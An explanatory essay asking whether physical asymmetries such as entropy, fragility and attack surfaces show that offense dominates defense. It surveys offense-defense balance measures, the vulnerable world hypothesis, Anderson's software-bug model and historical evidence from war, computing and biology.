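# Do physical asymmetries show that offense dominates?

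## What it means to say that offense dominates

In debates about war, computer security, disease and advanced AI, people often argue that attackers have an advantage over defenders because it is easier to destroy than to build. A bridge, for example, takes years to build and can fall in seconds. Scholars of international security discuss this advantage in terms of the offense-defense balance, which is how much an attacker must spend, relative to a defender, to achieve a given goal against a given target. Offense dominates when an attacker can expect to succeed while spending no more than the defender.

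Neither that definition nor looser versions of it include building. The online essay *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, for instance, compares protecting resources with conquering or destroying them. So "destroying is easier than building" is a different claim from "attacking is easier than protecting", and getting from the first to the second takes a further argument.

### Four costs of one bridge

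Suppose a bridge costs $100 million to build and $1 million to wreck when nobody is guarding it. Guarding it costs whatever the owner spends on barriers, patrols and inspections. Repairing it after an attack costs anything from a small sum to the full $100 million, depending on the damage.

Wrecking the bridge costs $1 million and building it costs $100 million, so the everyday remark that destroying is cheaper than building is true here. Whether offense dominates depends on how much the owner spends on protection and how much an attacker must then spend to wreck the protected bridge. Suppose $2 million of protection raises the attacker's cost to $20 million. The defender then has the advantage, spending a tenth of what the attacker spends. But if the site is hard to protect, $20 million of protection might raise the attacker's cost to only $5 million, which gives the attacker the advantage.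 The costs of building the bridge and of wrecking it unguarded are the same in both cases, so they cannot by themselves settle who has the advantage.

These two figures do matter in other ways. The $100 million is roughly what the owner stands to lose, which affects how much guarding is worth paying for. The $1 million is what an attack costs when the owner spends nothing on protection, and protection raises the cost from there. How fast it rises is a separate matter that depends on the bridge, the guards and the attacker.

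Owners can also defend a crossing by spending money on repair. If the attacker wants to close the crossing for a year and the owner can reopen it in a week, the attack has failed, even though nobody stopped it. But repair can be very slow. A container ship brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore in 2024. More than two years later, crews had largely finished the wooden platforms from which they will build the replacement, and the target date for the bridge itself was 2030, according to *The Key Bridge rebuild gets a new workspace — and a squishier deadline* (Gardner, 2026). The collapse was an accident, so it doesn't show what an attack would cost, but it does show that repair can take far longer than destruction, which benefits an attacker who wants lasting disruption.

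Destroying also differs from attacking because attackers own things that can be destroyed too. The mailing-list post *Re: eeyore and tigger* gives the example of missile defense. An incoming nuclear missile is expensive and carefully built, and the defender is the one trying to destroy it. If cheap drones could do that, the greater ease of destruction would help the defender. Whether cheap interceptors exist is a question for engineers, but even if breaking things were always cheaper than making them, that would not determine whether the attacker or the defender does the breaking.

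### From a dollar-for-dollar question to a ratio

The concept comes from research on why wars start, where "offense" usually meant capturing territory by defeating an army. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) argued that war is far more likely when conquest is easy, partly because easy conquest tempts aggressors and partly because it frightens everyone else.

Much of the modern discussion goes back to a 1978 article in which the political scientist Robert Jervis asked, among other questions, how much a state must spend on one kind of force, offensive or defensive, to offset each dollar its rival spends on the other. In 1995 Sean Lynn-Jones expressed this as a ratio. If a state must invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a state that has invested $1 million in defense, the balance is 3:1. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance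 and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), proposed a similar ratio, the cost of the forces the attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that these two definitions differ in more than wording. Under Lynn-Jones's definition, a single ratio is enough for victory at any level of spending, so if $3 million just beats $1 million, then $6 million must just beat $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann tie the ratio to what the defender has actually deployed, so the ratio can change as the defender spends more.

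There are good reasons to expect the balance between offense and defense to change as both sides' resources grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe imagine a state that builds a wall along its border. Half a wall is of little use because an attacker can go around it. A complete wall costs twice as much but is far more than twice as hard to overcome. They compare this to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that did not extend along the Belgian border. German planners exploited that gap in 1940. Cost seems to have been a large part of why the gap existed, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources. That claim is speculative, but the argument about the wall does not depend on it.

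Both older definitions also treat success as all or nothing, and as certain once the attacker has committed enough resources. That fits an attack on a bridge better than an attempt to disrupt a country's power supply, which may succeed only partly or only with some probability.

### Two measures

To allow for partial and uncertain success, Garfinkel and Dafoe start from a function that economists use to study contests. Let A be what the attacker invests, D what the defender invests, and S the degree of success, which might be the area captured, its economic value, or simply 1 for a win and 0 for a failure. The function F gives the success that the attacker can expect from any pair of investments:

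E[S] = F(A, D)

From it Garfinkel and Dafoe derive two measures. The ratio-for-success starts from a chosen level of success, here written s, and divides the defender's spending by the least that the attacker could spend to reach that level:

R(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = s}

Success-from-a-ratio runs the other way. It fixes the ratio of the two budgets and gives the result that the attacker can expect. If the defender spends r times as much as the attacker, then the attacker spends D/r, and the expected success is

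F(D/r, D)

Van Evera had already suggested both ideas in words for the case of conquest. One is how large a resource advantage an aggressor needs for a given chance of winning, and the other is how likely an aggressor with comparable resources would be to win.

Suppose, for example, that success means wrecking the bridge, that s is 50%, and that the figures (again invented) are as follows.

| Owner spends on guarding | Attacker must spend for an even chance | Ratio-for-success | Attacker's chance if both spend the same |
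|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $2 million | 2 | 75% |
| $8 million | $8 million | 1 | 50% |
| $16 million | $64 million | 0.25 | 10% |

With $4 million of guarding, the attacker needs half the owner's budget for an even chance, so the ratio is 4 divided by 2, or 2. With $16 million of guarding, the attacker needs four times the owner's budget, and the ratio falls to a quarter. If an even chance counts as expecting to succeed, offense dominates when the owner spends $4 million, barely dominates at $8 million, and no longer dominates at $16 million. The bridge, its materials and the attacker's tools are the same in all three cases, and only the owner's spending differs.

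As long as more spending always helps the attacker, the two measures agree on which side a case favors, because a ratio of 1 or more means at least an even chance of success at equal spending. A wealthy attacker will want to know how much an even chance costs, which is $64 million in the last row. A defender facing an attacker of roughly equal means will care more about the 10% chance of success at equal spending, and may find it alarming if the target is irreplaceable. A balance that favors defense therefore doesn't guarantee safety. It also leaves out how rich the two sides are. An attacker who can spend $64 million against $16 million has an even chance of success against the bridge, even though offense doesn't dominate.

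The ratio often causes confusion because writers define it in opposite directions. Garfinkel and Dafoe put the defender's spending first, so a larger number means an easier attack. Lynn-Jones, like Glaser and Kaufmann, puts the attacker's spending first, so a larger number means a harder attack, and the last row of the table would read 4:1. The term "offense dominant" can be confusing too. Van Evera uses it when conquest is merely easier than usual because, as he explains in a footnote, "It is almost never easier to conquer than to defend." A writer who uses the term this loosely may have shown that attack has become cheaper, which is much weaker than showing that an attacker can win on an equal budget.

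Nobody has a table like this one for a real war. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, doubted that anyone could directly measure a balance set by the technology of the day, but imagined an artificial standard. Each year the US Army would give one commander a fixed sum to equip a force and defend a position at its training center in California. It would give the attacking commander more and more money until the attack succeeded in, say, 70% or 90% of the exercises. The sum needed would be that year's figure. This is close to measuring the ratio-for-success by trial. Lynn-Jones added that repeating the exercise with larger or smaller forces might well give different answers.

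The result also depends on what we count. Garfinkel and Dafoe list money, military capabilities such as the number of armored divisions, and the loss of well-being that the spending causes. Money is the easiest to measure, but $2 million is negligible for a large state and more than most individuals can afford, so the same spending can cause different losses of well-being.

### One balance for each goal and each pair of opponents

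A general offense-defense balance would have to average over cases that have little in common. Garfinkel and Dafoe say it is sometimes better to speak of "an" offense-defense balance than "the" balance, because each one depends on an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. They note that most historical accounts of "the" balance are about European states trying to take territory from each other. After two decades of dispute over definitions, Lynn-Jones also recommended that scholars stop looking for a single balance.

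The Course Correct's *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance*, an essay about risks from AI and biotechnology, uses invented countries to show why the balance can vary even when everyone has the same technology. A country of open plains that wants half the territory of a mountainous neighbor must spend three times what the neighbor spends on defense. If it wants all of the territory, equal spending is enough, because the neighbor's small population cannot hold every valley. Against a different neighbor with an exposed coast, the plains country needs to spend only half as much as the defender. If the mountain country, whose army specializes in attack, tries to take half of the plains, it needs to spend only a sixth as much as the defender. These four balances range from strongly defensive to strongly offensive.

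The attacker's goal matters especially when the attacker wants to keep the target. An army that plans to cross a bridge gains nothing from the bridge being easy to destroy. Van Evera uses "offense" to mean taking and holding territory, which excludes raids that only do damage. Evidence about conquest therefore applies poorly to sabotage, and vice versa.

### The advantage of striking first

Jervis also asked whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to attack now or to wait. An advantage from attacking now is called first-strike advantage. Glaser and Kaufmann argued for treating it as a separate concept, and Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this. In the bridge example, a saboteur who arrives before the owner has hired any guards pays $1 million, the unguarded price. This advantage of moving early is separate because it can exist even if guards, once hired, would make the attack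 ruinously expensive.

Still, the easier conquest is, the more a state gains by striking first. Van Evera considers two states whose forces stand at 2 to 1, and a surprise strike by the weaker side that reverses the ratio. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to conquer, the strike changes little, because the side that struck now has only twice as many. If an attacker needs only one and a half times as many, the same strike makes conquest possible. But a successful surprise attack is weak evidence that conquest is easy, since the victim may have been unprepared.

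### Where physics is supposed to come in

People who think nature favors the attacker appeal to physical asymmetries, which are differences between harming and protecting that follow from how matter, living things or complex systems work, whatever anyone chooses to do. The entropy argument is that destroying is easier than protecting because far more arrangements of a thing's parts are broken than working. The fragility argument is that complex systems are easy to harm because damage to one part can stop the whole. The attack-surface argument is that attackers need only one gap, while defenders must cover the attack surface, which is every point where an attack could come. The entropy and fragility arguments bear most directly on the $1 million it costs to wreck an unguarded bridge. The attack-surface argument is about guarding, so it comes closer to addressing the balance between offense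 and defense.

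## The case that nature favors the attacker

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have defended both the entropy argument and the fragility argument for well over a decade, in debates about ethics rather than war. Their latest version, *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), is a reply to the philosopher William MacAskill. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill drew hope for the long-run future from the fact that people sometimes do good just because it is good, but rarely do bad things just because they are bad. Persson and Savulescu accept this but don't find it reassuring, because people also do harm as a means to something else, as a side effect, or by mistake, none of which requires a wish to harm. If harming is much easier than benefiting, such harm could be both common and enormous.

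### More ways to go badly than well

Part of Persson and Savulescu's case is that if things can go badly in many more ways than they can go well, unintended effects are much more likely to make matters worse than better. For example, ten books can stand in 3,628,800 orders, only one of which is alphabetical. Someone who knocks the books down and puts them back without looking will almost certainly spoil an alphabetical order and will almost never create one.

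The entropy argument takes its name from physics, where entropy measures how many arrangements of an object's smallest parts are consistent with its overall state. Matter left alone tends toward states with many possible arrangements, because those arrangements outnumber the others.

The argument extends to attackers, even though they don't act at random, because an attacker can usually settle for any of the bad outcomes, while a defender has to keep things within a small set of good ones. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, observe that there are innumerable ways for things to go wrong and that nobody can guard against all of them. This means that nobody can ensure safety, even though a killer can ensure a death. Causing harm may also take less knowledge. They point out that spreading an infection requires much less medical understanding than discovering a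 vaccine.

Laid out in steps, the entropy argument is:

1. Things can go badly in many more ways than they can go well.
2. Nobody steers an unintended effect, so it will more probably make things worse than better.
3. Someone who means to do harm can use any of the bad ways, and nobody can protect against all of them.
4. Therefore accidents and attacks both tend toward harm, and harming is easier than protecting.

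The first premise can be established by counting in the case of the bookshelf, but it is a judgment when applied to a life or a society, because Persson and Savulescu offer no method for counting the ways, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

They support it by observing that a good life needs a constant supply of food, shelter, medicine and much else. A bad life needs no effort, because a person who does nothing will soon be hungry, cold and ill. Good conditions therefore last only as long as somebody maintains them, while their absence can last forever without any effort. This makes accidents especially worrying when many people use powerful technology, since the effects spread widely and are hard to foresee. "A simple mistake, and hell might break loose," they write, whereas nobody could create a paradise by mistake.

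### Systems that stop when one part fails

Upkeep is hard partly because there is so much to keep up. Persson and Savulescu claim that it is much easier to disrupt a well-functioning system, such as an organism or an ecosystem, than to keep it functioning. Their fragility argument, in steps, is:

1. An organism or an ecosystem functions well only while many of its parts function well together.
2. Damage to any one of those parts may break down the whole.
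3. So anyone who wants to preserve the system must look after all the parts, while anyone who wants to stop it need only damage one.
4. The loss is often irreversible, as it is with a life or a limb.
5. Therefore it is easier to harm than to benefit, and the harm tends to last longer.

In the 2011 paper, Persson and Savulescu compare a person's life to a house of cards. Removing one card can bring the house down, but keeping it standing requires all or most of the cards to stay in place.

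Persson and Savulescu use the same point to argue that killing does more harm than saving a life does good. Suppose a woman has forty good years ahead of her. Killing her today is enough to deprive her of all forty, but saving her today isn't enough to give them to her. She must also have food and escape every later illness and accident, so her rescuer deserves credit for only one of countless conditions. So even if saving lives were as easy as taking them, which they deny, the power to benefit would still be smaller than the power to harm. They note that the reasoning reverses for a life worse than nonexistence.

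In their best-known illustration, anyone with a car in a crowded city could kill several people on any day by driving into a crowd, but hardly anyone could save that many. To save a crowd, a person must come across one in danger and be able to remove the danger, and both are rare.

John Harris, a philosopher who criticized Persson and Savulescu's earlier work in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, thought their claim that harming is easier than helping "manifestly absurd". He cited vaccines and a man named Schuringa who averted a terrorist attack. Persson and Savulescu answer that they never denied such rescues happen, and that Schuringa could save people only because someone else had put them in danger. They make a similar point about charity. They estimate that most people in rich countries could save about 1,350 lives over a lifetime by giving to the most effective aid agencies, but only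 because the world is very unequal and other people have already built the agencies.

They add that a fair comparison would give killers the same advantages. We would have to imagine "harm agencies" that sold cheap ways of killing, and suppose there were none of the laws and security measures that now discourage pilots, doctors and chefs from abusing their positions. This comparison uses the price of doing harm when there is no protection, like the $1 million it takes to wreck the bridge when nobody is watching. It may show that people have more opportunities to harm than to rescue, but it leaves out how much protection the laws and security measures provide and what they cost.

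The contrast between harm and benefit is most striking for the largest harms. Persson and Savulescu argue that human technology has produced weapons of mass destruction but no instrument that could do a comparable amount of good, because harming is easier. A superpower could use its nuclear weapons to end all worthwhile life on Earth permanently, which they call Ultimate Harm. They hold that no benefit could match this, because nobody can ensure that worthwhile life continues forever. Harris had objected that someone could save the world just as quickly by killing the person about to destroy it. Persson and Savulescu reply that the rescue would last only until the next such person or the next asteroid. In *Unfit for the future*, an essay drawn from their book of that name, Savulescu and Persson (2012) add that science has increased the power to benefit but has increased the power to harm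 even more.

### Fragility that grows with technology

Evolution determined how fragile organisms and ecosystems are, but the systems people build can become more fragile as people keep adding parts to them. David Manheim proposes in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) that if technological development continues indefinitely, the systems civilization depends on will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

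The starting point is a simple model. Suppose a system needs every one of its N components, and that each component fails independently, the first with probability F₁, the second with probability F₂, and so on. Then the probability that the system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − F_N)

Suppose a system needs all of its components to work, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. A system with 10 components then has about a 10% chance of failing that year. With 100 components the chance is 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%, even though each component is as reliable as before.

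Manheim illustrates the trend with farming. A family farm once depended on the family, a blacksmith and some draft animals. Losing any of these could eventually end the farm, but neighbors could often lend a replacement, and farms seldom suffered such losses at the same time. A modern farm may depend on satellite positioning, specialized computer chips and software running on distant servers. If the servers fail, a corn farm may be unable to run its irrigation, and a dairy farm that no longer keeps paper records may not know what feed to order. Every farm using those servers would have the problem at once. Manheim thinks the risk is probably not critical yet.

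Manheim says the hypothesis fails if any of several assumptions is false. New technology must keep favoring efficiency over resilience in at least one critical system, such as agriculture or transport. Resources must not become so abundant that everyone can easily afford backups. And weaknesses must remain hard to spot, because engineers who could foresee each failure could prepare for it cheaply.

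For a failure to become a collapse, three more things have to be true. People must be unable to go back to simpler systems, as when a farm has scrapped its old equipment and the workers who knew how to use it have retired. Failures must be rare enough that systems grow too complex to maintain or replace before anything goes wrong. And failures must either set each other off or have a common cause. Car makers discovered a common cause in 2011, when the tsunami in Japan shut down a pigment factory. They had tried to reduce the risks in their supply chains, but all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from that factory.

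Firms have reasons to guard against breakdowns, but Manheim expects them to spend too little, because a firm can lose no more than its own value, however much damage its failure does to others. Moderate spending may even make things worse. It makes failures less frequent, and in the longer gaps between them people build larger and more tightly connected systems, so more fails when one of them does.

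Manheim disagrees with Persson and Savulescu about nature, however. Persson and Savulescu cite ecosystems as easily broken. Manheim, following the ecologist C. S. Holling, cites them as resilient, because many species can fill the same role and a loss in one place need not spread. Engineers tend to remove this duplication because it is inefficient. Manheim grants that systems they have deliberately designed for resilience, such as computer networks, are not fragile. So the fragility Manheim describes comes largely from what people choose to build and pay for, which makes it a doubtful example of a physical asymmetry.

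The hypothesis is also more about accidents than attacks. Manheim points out that policing people with bad intentions would not reduce the risk, because a collapse can happen without anyone intending it. Still, a factory or server that a whole industry depends on would be an obvious target for anyone who did want to cause a collapse.

### Paddy and Brian

The attack-surface argument is about finding a weak point that nobody has protected. The computer scientist Ross Anderson quantified it with an invented contest in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to steal a list of informers in Belfast. Brian works for the army and has to stop him, so he must learn of each bug in the software before Paddy does.

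The software is a large product like Windows 2000. Anderson supposes that it has 1,000,000 bugs, and that a tester would need 1,000,000,000 hours on average to come across any particular one. With a million bugs to stumble on, someone testing the software finds one about every 1,000 hours:

1,000,000,000 hours ÷ 1,000,000 bugs = 1,000 hours per bug

Paddy has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year, which yields one bug. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs, control of the commercial laboratories that evaluate software, and help from allied countries, which together give him 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

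Anderson mistakenly writes that after a year Brian has found 100,000 bugs and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. At 1,000 hours per bug, Brian would find only 10,000 bugs in his 10,000,000 hours, or 1% of the total, so the chance is 1%. The printed figures would be right if Brian had ten times as many hours.

The correction strengthens the argument. Brian does 10,000 times as much work as Paddy but has only a 1% chance of knowing the one bug that matters. In Anderson's paper, Brian finds that bug after ten years, by which time Paddy has found nine more. On the corrected figures, Brian has only about a 10% chance of knowing any given bug even after ten years, and his chance of knowing all ten of Paddy's is below one in a billion. Brian also needs Microsoft to act on his reports, and Anderson jokes that by then it will have set its email to discard them because he sends so many.

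If both sides find bugs at random, Paddy needs about 700 hours for an even chance of finding one that Brian doesn't know. Dividing Brian's 10,000,000 hours by Paddy's 700 gives a ratio-for-success of about 14,000, where anything above 1 favors the attacker.

"Paddy has thermodynamics on his side," Anderson concludes. Thermodynamics can predict how a gas will behave without tracking any single molecule, because there are so many of them. In the same way, nobody can say which bug Paddy will find, but with a million to choose from it is very unlikely to be one of Brian's. As Anderson presents it, the argument is:

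1. A large, complex system contains a great many flaws.
2. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has not found.
3. Different testers find different flaws, so even a defender who finds thousands will probably miss the attacker's.
4. Therefore an attacker with very moderate resources can break anything large and complex.

Anderson considers the objection that most bugs are harmless. If only 1% of them, or 10,000, affect security, finding one takes 100,000 hours, so Paddy must recruit about 100 volunteers or trade information with other groups. But in his 10,000,000 hours, Brian now finds only 100 of these bugs, again 1% of them. The attack takes 100 times as many hours as before, but still far fewer than an effective defense.

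One of two better options is to remove a whole class of bugs with a single fix, instead of finding them one at a time. If half of the security bugs were stack overflows, a common kind of memory error, a new compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) might remove them all. Paddy's group would then need twice as long to find each bug, or ten times as long if the fix removed nine tenths of the bugs.

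The other solution is to minimize the part of the system that security depends on, which engineers call the trusted computing base. If it contained only 100 bugs, each as hard to find as before, Paddy working alone would need 10,000,000 hours, or 10,000 years, to find one. Anderson recommends a small core because Brian's experts could hope to check it completely.

According to Anderson, engineers had understood the value of a small core since the early 1970s, but few products were likely to have one soon because it would make applications harder to write, and companies like Microsoft had succeeded by making things easy for developers. This obstacle is commercial, like much else in the paper, whose main thesis is that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. For example, an American intelligence agency that discovers a flaw in Windows can report it and protect 250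 million Americans, or keep quiet and use it against 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. Anderson expects the agency to keep quiet, partly because its successes abroad will earn it credit while foreign successes against Americans will probably go unnoticed. Agencies in small countries have even more reason to keep quiet, because they have fewer citizens to protect and more foreigners to attack.

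Anderson distinguishes these incentives from the "technical bias in favour of attack", which they make worse. Only the technical bias could count as a physical asymmetry. It depends on software having very many bugs and on testers finding different ones. Both ways to avoid it work by ensuring that there are not very many bugs.

### One discovery is enough

Paddy searches a single product for a flaw that somebody has already put there. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a much larger search, through everything people could ever invent. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of gray. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If the urn contains one and research continues, somebody will eventually draw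 it, and nobody can put it back.

Bostrom's main illustration is an imagined history in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon out of a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real ones require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. In the imagined history, governments might try to suppress the discovery, but physicists elsewhere would repeat it, and glass and metal are everywhere. Before the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody could have known whether nuclear weapons would be easy to make, so Bostrom thinks we were lucky that they turned out to be hard.

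Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is much like the present world, states can't reliably stop small groups from acting illegally, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

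The range of motives matters because it includes what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. If only one person in ten million would set off an easily made nuclear bomb, a world of eight billion people would contain 800 such people. Together they might end civilization, even though none of them could do it alone.

A technology can therefore qualify in two ways. It can make moderate destruction extremely easy, or it can make extreme destruction moderately easy. Suppose a five-person team with some skill could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive that. If the same team could in the same time produce a biological agent able to kill billions, civilization would probably last only a few years. (Bostrom also describes black balls that have little to do with ease,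 such as a weapon that rewards whichever great power strikes first.)

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) defines "recipes for ruin" as simple, easily executed and immensely destructive recipes that are nearly impossible to govern. They could end humanity, or at least do catastrophic damage to the world. Nielsen (2025) acknowledges in *ASI existential risk* that no such recipe is known, but there is no guarantee that none exists. Nielsen also writes that "there is no intrinsic requirement for symmetry", so a cheap weapon need not have a cheap defense.

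One reason to take the possibility seriously is that destructive energy is itself inexpensive. Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost around $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. The first nuclear weapons were very expensive for other reasons, and before the 1940s nobody could have been sure that there was no cheaper way to build them.

Nielsen argues that an easy recipe for ruin could exist without ever having occurred by chance, because chance explores very little. Even over billions of years, natural processes produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while people who understand what they are looking for can go straight to the dangerous ones. This adds to the entropy argument, which concerns outcomes that are common among all the possibilities, because a recipe for ruin could be extremely rare and still be easy to follow once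 somebody had found it.

Nielsen imagines a planet whose air is carbon dioxide, where fire would be almost unknown. Its sand is made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants could live for ages without suspecting any danger. But once they learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, any of them could start a fire hot enough to break down the carbon dioxide and feed on the oxygen it released, and the fire would spread across the sands. With ordinary sand, the same knowledge would have been harmless. Nielsen concludes that whether recipes for ruin exist depends on accidents of history as well as on the laws of physics. Similarly, whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends on its hosts' immune systems.

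Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, doubts that people could avoid dangerous knowledge without also giving up useful knowledge. Quantum mechanics and relativity contributed to modern medicine, materials and computing, and also to nuclear weapons. A deep understanding of matter lets people do more good and more harm with it. Nielsen is particularly worried that advanced AI would speed up the discovery of both kinds of knowledge.

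Bostrom and Nielsen add a claim that could be true even if defenders usually have the advantage. If protection were cheaper than attack for 999 of every 1,000 inventions, the remaining one could still devastate civilization, provided it was cheap and destructive enough and no defense arrived in time. Brian fails by missing one bug among a million, and on this view a civilization could fail in a similar way. Bostrom allows that an effective defense would remove this vulnerability. A world with easily made nuclear weapons would stop being vulnerable once it had an affordable way to keep the explosions from doing unacceptable damage. But he suspects that there may be no such protection against nuclear weapons.

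Neither Bostrom nor Nielsen claims to have shown that the urn contains a black ball. Bostrom calls it an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that the answer is no. Nielsen has named the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis, on which it is extremely unlikely that anyone will ever discover a black ball, and sees a range of positions in between. More recently, in *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, since the answer changes as technology and institutions do. "It's much easier to start a fire than to defend against it," Nielsen writes, but the essay also describes how societies have learned to live with fire through building materials, fire codes and constant watchfulness. In the United States, these measures cost more than $300 billion a year as of 2014. Nielsen thinks logic can't settle whether deeper understanding tends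 to produce more good than bad, because that is an empirical question about our universe.

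## The case that defense keeps pace

People who expect protection to keep up with attack give three main reasons: protection has kept up so far, open societies are good at discovering new protections, and some asymmetries favor the defender. If Nielsen is right that only evidence can settle the matter, history is the natural place to start.

### Six centuries without a trend

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023), Maxwell Tabarrok found little sign of large shifts toward attackers in computing, war or biology.

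The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet Tabarrok observes that viruses and ransomware still don't endanger a large share of what the internet economy produces, and that no country has gained a decisive advantage. Someone in the 1970s might have expected a disaster if told that terrorists would one day carry more computing power in their pockets than IBM had ever produced. The US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, or roughly fivefold. That is faster than the American economy grew, but about what one would expect as more of the economy moved online.

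For war, Tabarrok uses a graph of the share of the world's population that died in conflict each year from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies widely from year to year but has almost no long-run trend. It was about the same in 1640, when soldiers fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and aircraft.

The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a million-fold, with no noticeable change in how often biological attacks happen or how much damage they do. This is the weakest of the three comparisons, because attacks are so rare that even a large increase in risk could go unnoticed for decades.

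Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers must also defend themselves. An invader has to hold the land it conquers, and hackers have to protect their own computers. A technology that makes invading easier therefore makes conquests harder to keep, and may change the balance of power very little. Tabarrok concludes that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance needs strong evidence, though he allows that AI could differ from earlier technologies.

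The explanation works for states but not for everyone. In a reply to Tabarrok, the computer scientist Wei Dai pointed out that a person who wants to destroy the world with an engineered disease isn't also a defender. Manheim, who proposed the fragile world hypothesis, added that if the need to defend kept the balance stable in the past, we should worry more about biological weapons.

### What the death rate measures

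In *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe raises a more basic objection, that deaths in war don't measure the offense-defense balance. Each pair of opponents has its own balance, so there is no single worldwide level to track, unlike with carbon dioxide in the air. Offense-defense theory also makes conflicting predictions about deaths. Wars should be more frequent when attack is easy but longer when defense is strong, and long wars can kill more people, as the First World War did.

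O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead, because some theorists expect the number of states in a region to fall when offense has the advantage. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land. O'Keefe is 99% confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1%. By this measure, the change has been enormous and seems to favor conquerors. But states also grow through settlement, marriage and treaties, so territory is an imperfect measure too.

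Ben Stewart, who also replied to Tabarrok, drew a narrower conclusion from the same graph. He said it may show that changes in the offense-defense balance have little effect on how often or how fiercely states fight, rather than that technology doesn't change the balance.

The graph also plots death rates on a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 1 death per 100,000 people to 10 looks the same as a rise from 10 to 100. Among eight billion people, these rates would mean 80,000, 800,000 and 8 million deaths a year. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that this scale makes the record look steadier than it is, since the rate has swung by several orders of magnitude. O'Keefe agrees, though he thinks the lack of a long-run trend is still a kind of stability.

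Anyone worried about the survival of civilization will care more about the worst spikes in the death rate than about its trend. O'Keefe reads the graph as showing that those spikes have grown. Before 1600 no conflict killed more than 100 people per 100,000, and since then several have done so in each century. One reader replied that the weapons may not be responsible. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5% of the population but hardly affected the worldwide rate, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet at once. On that view, more countries now go to war at the same time, but war has not necessarily become more destructive for each of them.

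The record also omits weapons that people could have used but didn't. The essayist Gwern, also replying to Tabarrok, noted that engineers could have built nuclear weapons far more destructive than any that armies adopted. Governments had no practical use for them. Perhaps fewer than ten governments have ever had that choice, so their restraint is weak evidence about what others would do.

The computing record has a similar problem. States keep most of their cyberattacks secret, and people choose what to put online partly based on what they think they can protect. If attacks had been much easier, people might have done less banking online, and the losses could still have been a small share of a smaller internet economy.

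### Paying to restore the balance

In a later essay, Tabarrok gave a different reason for expecting stability, which is that defenders spend more on protection when attacks become cheaper. Tabarrok compared people who ignore this to those who predicted that civilization would collapse when oil became scarce. They projected the rising price of oil but forgot that buyers would switch to something else. If oil rises to $200 a barrel, a plastics manufacturer that can use $150 worth of vegetable oil instead will pay $150.

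Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot a president, for example. The Secret Service didn't accept more assassinations. It bought armored cars and put presidents behind bulletproof glass. Similarly, if $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy would pay for any effective countermeasure that cost less than the carriers it stood to lose. In general, if an attack would cost the owner L and the cheapest protection against it costs P, the most that the owner has to bear is

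min(L, P)

The more valuable the target, the more its owner can afford to spend on protecting it.

This argument can hold even if the balance shifts toward offense. In the invented figures for the bridge, an owner who spent $8 million on guarding forced an attacker to spend $8 million for an even chance of success. Suppose a new tool cuts every attacker's costs by 90%, to $800,000 in this case. The owner then doubles spending on guarding to $16 million, which raises the attacker's cost to $6.4 million. Attacks may be nearly as rare as before, so counting wrecked bridges would reveal little of the change. But the ratio-for-success has risen from 1 to 2.5, a large shift toward offense.

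The equilibrium argument supports O'Keefe's point about measurement. If defenders adjust, damage can stay level while the balance shifts, and the shift will appear in their spending, which can be a heavy burden. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because a few weapons are then enough to deter an attack. They do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because deterrence then requires heavy arming and any wars are long and destructive. A very large offensive advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be shorter and less destructive.

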